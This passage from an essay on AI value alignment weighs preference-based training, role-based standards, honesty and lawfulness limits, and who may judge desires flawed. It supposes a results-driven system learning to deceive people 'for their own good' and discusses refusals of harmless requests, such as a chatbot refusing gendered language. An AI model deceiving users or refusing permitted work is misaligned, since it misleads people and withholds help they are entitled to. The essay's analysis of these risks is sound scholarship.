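Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that developers already use preferences as evidence of what a system ought to do, though developers describe the work differently. When a company trains a chatbot on human ratings, it often asks raters which answer is more helpful or less harmful, so the raters are judging answers by a standard rather than reporting what they would enjoy. If a company asked users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that could reproduce copyrighted short stories, most might say yes, but their answers would be poor evidence of what the chatbot ought to do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that the copyright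 holders might deserve a veto.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead that each system follow standards suited to its role. Human jobs already work like this. A good pharmacist tries to give customers what they need but will not sell them poison to use on a relative. A good general-purpose assistant, in their account, does not assume it knows what a person wants. When the person faces a hard choice between very different options, it helps them choose without pretending to know which is best. It puts their values ahead of a hasty request, and lets those values change without manipulating them. It also respects other people, so it might try to dissuade someone who wants to hurt another person in anger, and might refuse to help.

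On this account, the people affected by a system should negotiate these standards. They are unlikely to agree on a single ranking of all possible outcomes, but they can agree that a self-driving car should obey the rules of the road. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that trying to build one machine to satisfy humanity's combined preferences would more likely end in "a tyranny of creator values". They also want the standards to be fair, and favour a demanding test, under which developers should be able to justify a standard to each person affected on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. The sister could reasonably reject a rule that let her brother have her letters burned.

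Kazeev and Phan object that if the people negotiating hold harmful values, the negotiation may endorse those values. Suppose a town is agreeing on standards for an assistant that gives parenting advice, and most of its parents believe in hitting their children. An actual negotiation might well permit the assistant to recommend hitting. Giving more weight to those most at risk would not always help, because they may accept the practice too, as many of the girls in UNICEF's surveys accepted wife-beating.

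Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can answer that a child could reasonably reject the rule, even if no child in the town does, because they allow for standards that people *would* agree to as well as those they have agreed to. This answers the charge, but somebody now has to decide that the child's objection would be reasonable and that the parents' insistence is not. The child's protection then comes from a judgement about which desires deserve consideration, not from the negotiation alone. Hens are worse off, because they cannot negotiate and somebody must first decide whether to speak for them.

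### Competence within limits

Kazeev and Phan would rather state the limits openly than hope that a negotiation produces them. In their proposal, an AI system tries to be as competent as possible while staying accurate, honest and lawful. It must not give up even a little honesty for a much better result. If no answer satisfies all the limits, it declines.

Competence means getting results rather than approval. Developers would judge a business plan by whether the business survives and medical advice by whether patients get better, so a chatbot would gain nothing by flattering people. But a system judged only by results could learn to deceive people for their own good. For example, patients may be more likely to take a treatment if they overestimate how well it works, and leaving out some facts may persuade someone to abandon a hopeless business. The honesty limit forbids such deception.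 Like an honest doctor, the system may choose what to emphasise and when to mention it, but it may not make things up.

The limits are less strict in practice than they sound. An assistant may write a persuasive sales pitch as long as it does not invent a customer testimonial. Kazeev and Phan admit that users would abandon an assistant that scolded them for wanting a pitch, so they aim for one that is more honest than the society around it but not perfectly honest.

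One objection is that the public should decide how AI behaves, rather than a few researchers. Kazeev and Phan answer that a fair vote can still produce a bad rule, and that majorities have often supported discrimination. They add that training on human ratings is not democratic, since it reflects whichever raters a company happened to pay. They would publish the limits they propose, with reasons, and communities, researchers and regulators could challenge them. Their answer shows that training on ratings has no better claim to democratic support than their proposal. It doesn't show that their proposal has enough, because being able to challenge a rule is worth less than having a vote on it.

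Another objection is that accuracy, honesty and the rule of law are Western ideals. Kazeev and Phan grant that any defence of them comes from some tradition, but say that each has a benchmark that does not depend on what the population prefers. Accuracy is judged against the facts, and the competence of advice by its results. Honesty depends on whether a system's statements match its own estimate of what is true, and lawfulness on whether officials apply rules predictably.

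An external benchmark can measure how well a system meets a standard without showing that the standard is right. A thermometer, for example, measures a room's temperature regardless of what anyone wants, but people still have to decide how warm the room should be. Kazeev and Phan concede that these benchmarks are themselves a choice made within a tradition, though one that AI developers have already accepted in practice.

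The paper gives two reasons for choosing its limits. Early on, it appeals to people's aspirations for AI, so the limits rest on a kind of idealised desire and are only as good as those aspirations. The second reason, which it calls "an objectivity of means, not of ends", comes later, when it distinguishes its proposal from Yudkowsky's Coherent Extrapolated Volition. It says that almost any goal is easier to achieve with accurate information, honest dealing, competence and predictable rules.

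The later reason depends much less on what people want, but it gives little protection against bad goals, because good methods help people with bad goals too. Kazeev and Phan judge success by the user's goal in most disputes about results. The lawfulness limit would stop an assistant from helping Oedipus commit murder. It would do less to prevent harm that the law allows, and they report that parents may lawfully hit their children at home in more than 130 jurisdictions. An accurate assistant would tell a parent who wants a well-behaved child that hitting is harmful and ineffective. That might change the parent's mind, but it would not persuade someone who simply thinks a naughty child deserves pain.

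A government can apply a cruel law in a perfectly predictable way. Kazeev and Phan treat unjust laws as a separate problem, and say that developers would keep other safeguards against requests that are lawful but harmful. The hardest cases would depend mostly on those safeguards, which need a standard of harm that accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules do not provide. Kazeev and Phan begin with one of the most sweeping attacks on human preferences, but the limits they propose mainly restrict how an AI system may help people, and leave people free to choose most of their goals.

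### Who decides which desires are flawed?

Stronger limits would be more open to the objection that they are paternalistic, meaning that they interfere with a person's choices for that person's own good. *Positive Alignment* (2026) asks when an AI system may protect a user's long-term flourishing by resisting what the user says they want, and who has the standing to define flourishing, but it leaves both questions open.

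Somebody must decide which desires are flawed, and that person's own desires may be flawed too. A developer who thinks evolution, habit and self-interest have distorted what people want has to admit that they may have distorted what she wants. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) describes a version of this problem in training. People often behave badly, so machines should not simply imitate them. But if the trainers remove the bad behaviour from the examples, the machine learns the trainers' principles. Appointing someone to supervise the trainers doesn't solve the problem, because the supervisor's principles may also be flawed.

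The developer also has power over the people whose desires she judges. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) argues that a person or organisation that sets limits on an AI system could in principle coerce its users through those limits. One of its examples is a chatbot that refuses a request to use gendered language in an email. Whether this is coercion depends on the circumstances. Someone who can easily switch to another chatbot loses less than someone who finds the same rule everywhere. A company may also be tempted to call a desire flawed because satisfying it would be expensive or embarrassing.

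The best reply begins with the fact that anyone who builds these systems has to judge desires. A company that ranks posts by clicks has decided that its users' impulses count for more than their considered answers. A robot that burns the letters when the brother asks puts his desire ahead of his sister's. A rule against fallible people choosing between desires would therefore also stop them from building these systems.

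That puts everyone in the same position, but it does not justify any particular limit. The reply also needs an account of how fallible people can improve on each other's judgement. A checker does not have to be wiser than the person making a request, as long as the two tend to make different mistakes. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 requests would do harm, and that a checker wrongly allows a tenth of the harmful requests and wrongly refuses a tenth of the harmless ones. Ten harmful requests then get through instead of 100, but 90 harmless ones are refused. The checker is worth having if the harm is murder, but not if it is only a taste for dull music.

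This argument favours a few narrow limits on serious harm. It also favours having a checker refuse rather than steer, because a wrong refusal usually leaves things as they were, while wrongly steering someone's life may do lasting damage. Yudkowsky's proposal similarly set a much lower bar for preventing things than for starting them.

The case for limiting which desires a system satisfies is strongest when satisfying one would harm someone who objects. Stopping Oedipus is meant to protect his sons, not to improve him, so it isn't paternalism. Almost no one would dispute that the sons' wish to live counts.

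When the harm falls on the person making the request, that person can sometimes set the limit. Odysseus told his crew to tie him to the mast before he heard the Sirens, and to ignore him if he begged for release. An unwilling addict, or a Twitter user who dislikes the political posts that hold their attention, could ask a system to hold them to a limit in the same way. The contented drinker would not ask for this, but an honest assistant could tell him what drinking is doing to his health and friendships, then leave the choice to him. Some defenders of the flawed-desire view will find this too weak, but their claim that his life is going badly rests on a disputed standard, and if they are wrong, overriding him would take away his freedom without helping him.

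Societies do sometimes go further and accept some deliberate shaping of desires. Kanwal and Tran note that schools teach children to value fairness and tolerance, public health campaigns try to make people want to stop smoking, and medical ethics distinguishes a patient's own choice from one that results from coercion or illness. But citizens can usually vote out the government responsible for a school curriculum, and a patient can often appeal against a doctor's decision. Someone who objects to a chatbot's rules may have no comparable remedy.

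The reply is weakest when the person making the request and the checker share a flaw, because the calculation depends on them making different mistakes. If the people who write the limits buy cheap eggs without thinking about the hens, a thousand more checkers like them will not notice anything wrong. To catch such a mistake, they would have to let people whose views most of them reject, such as Kateman, challenge the limits.
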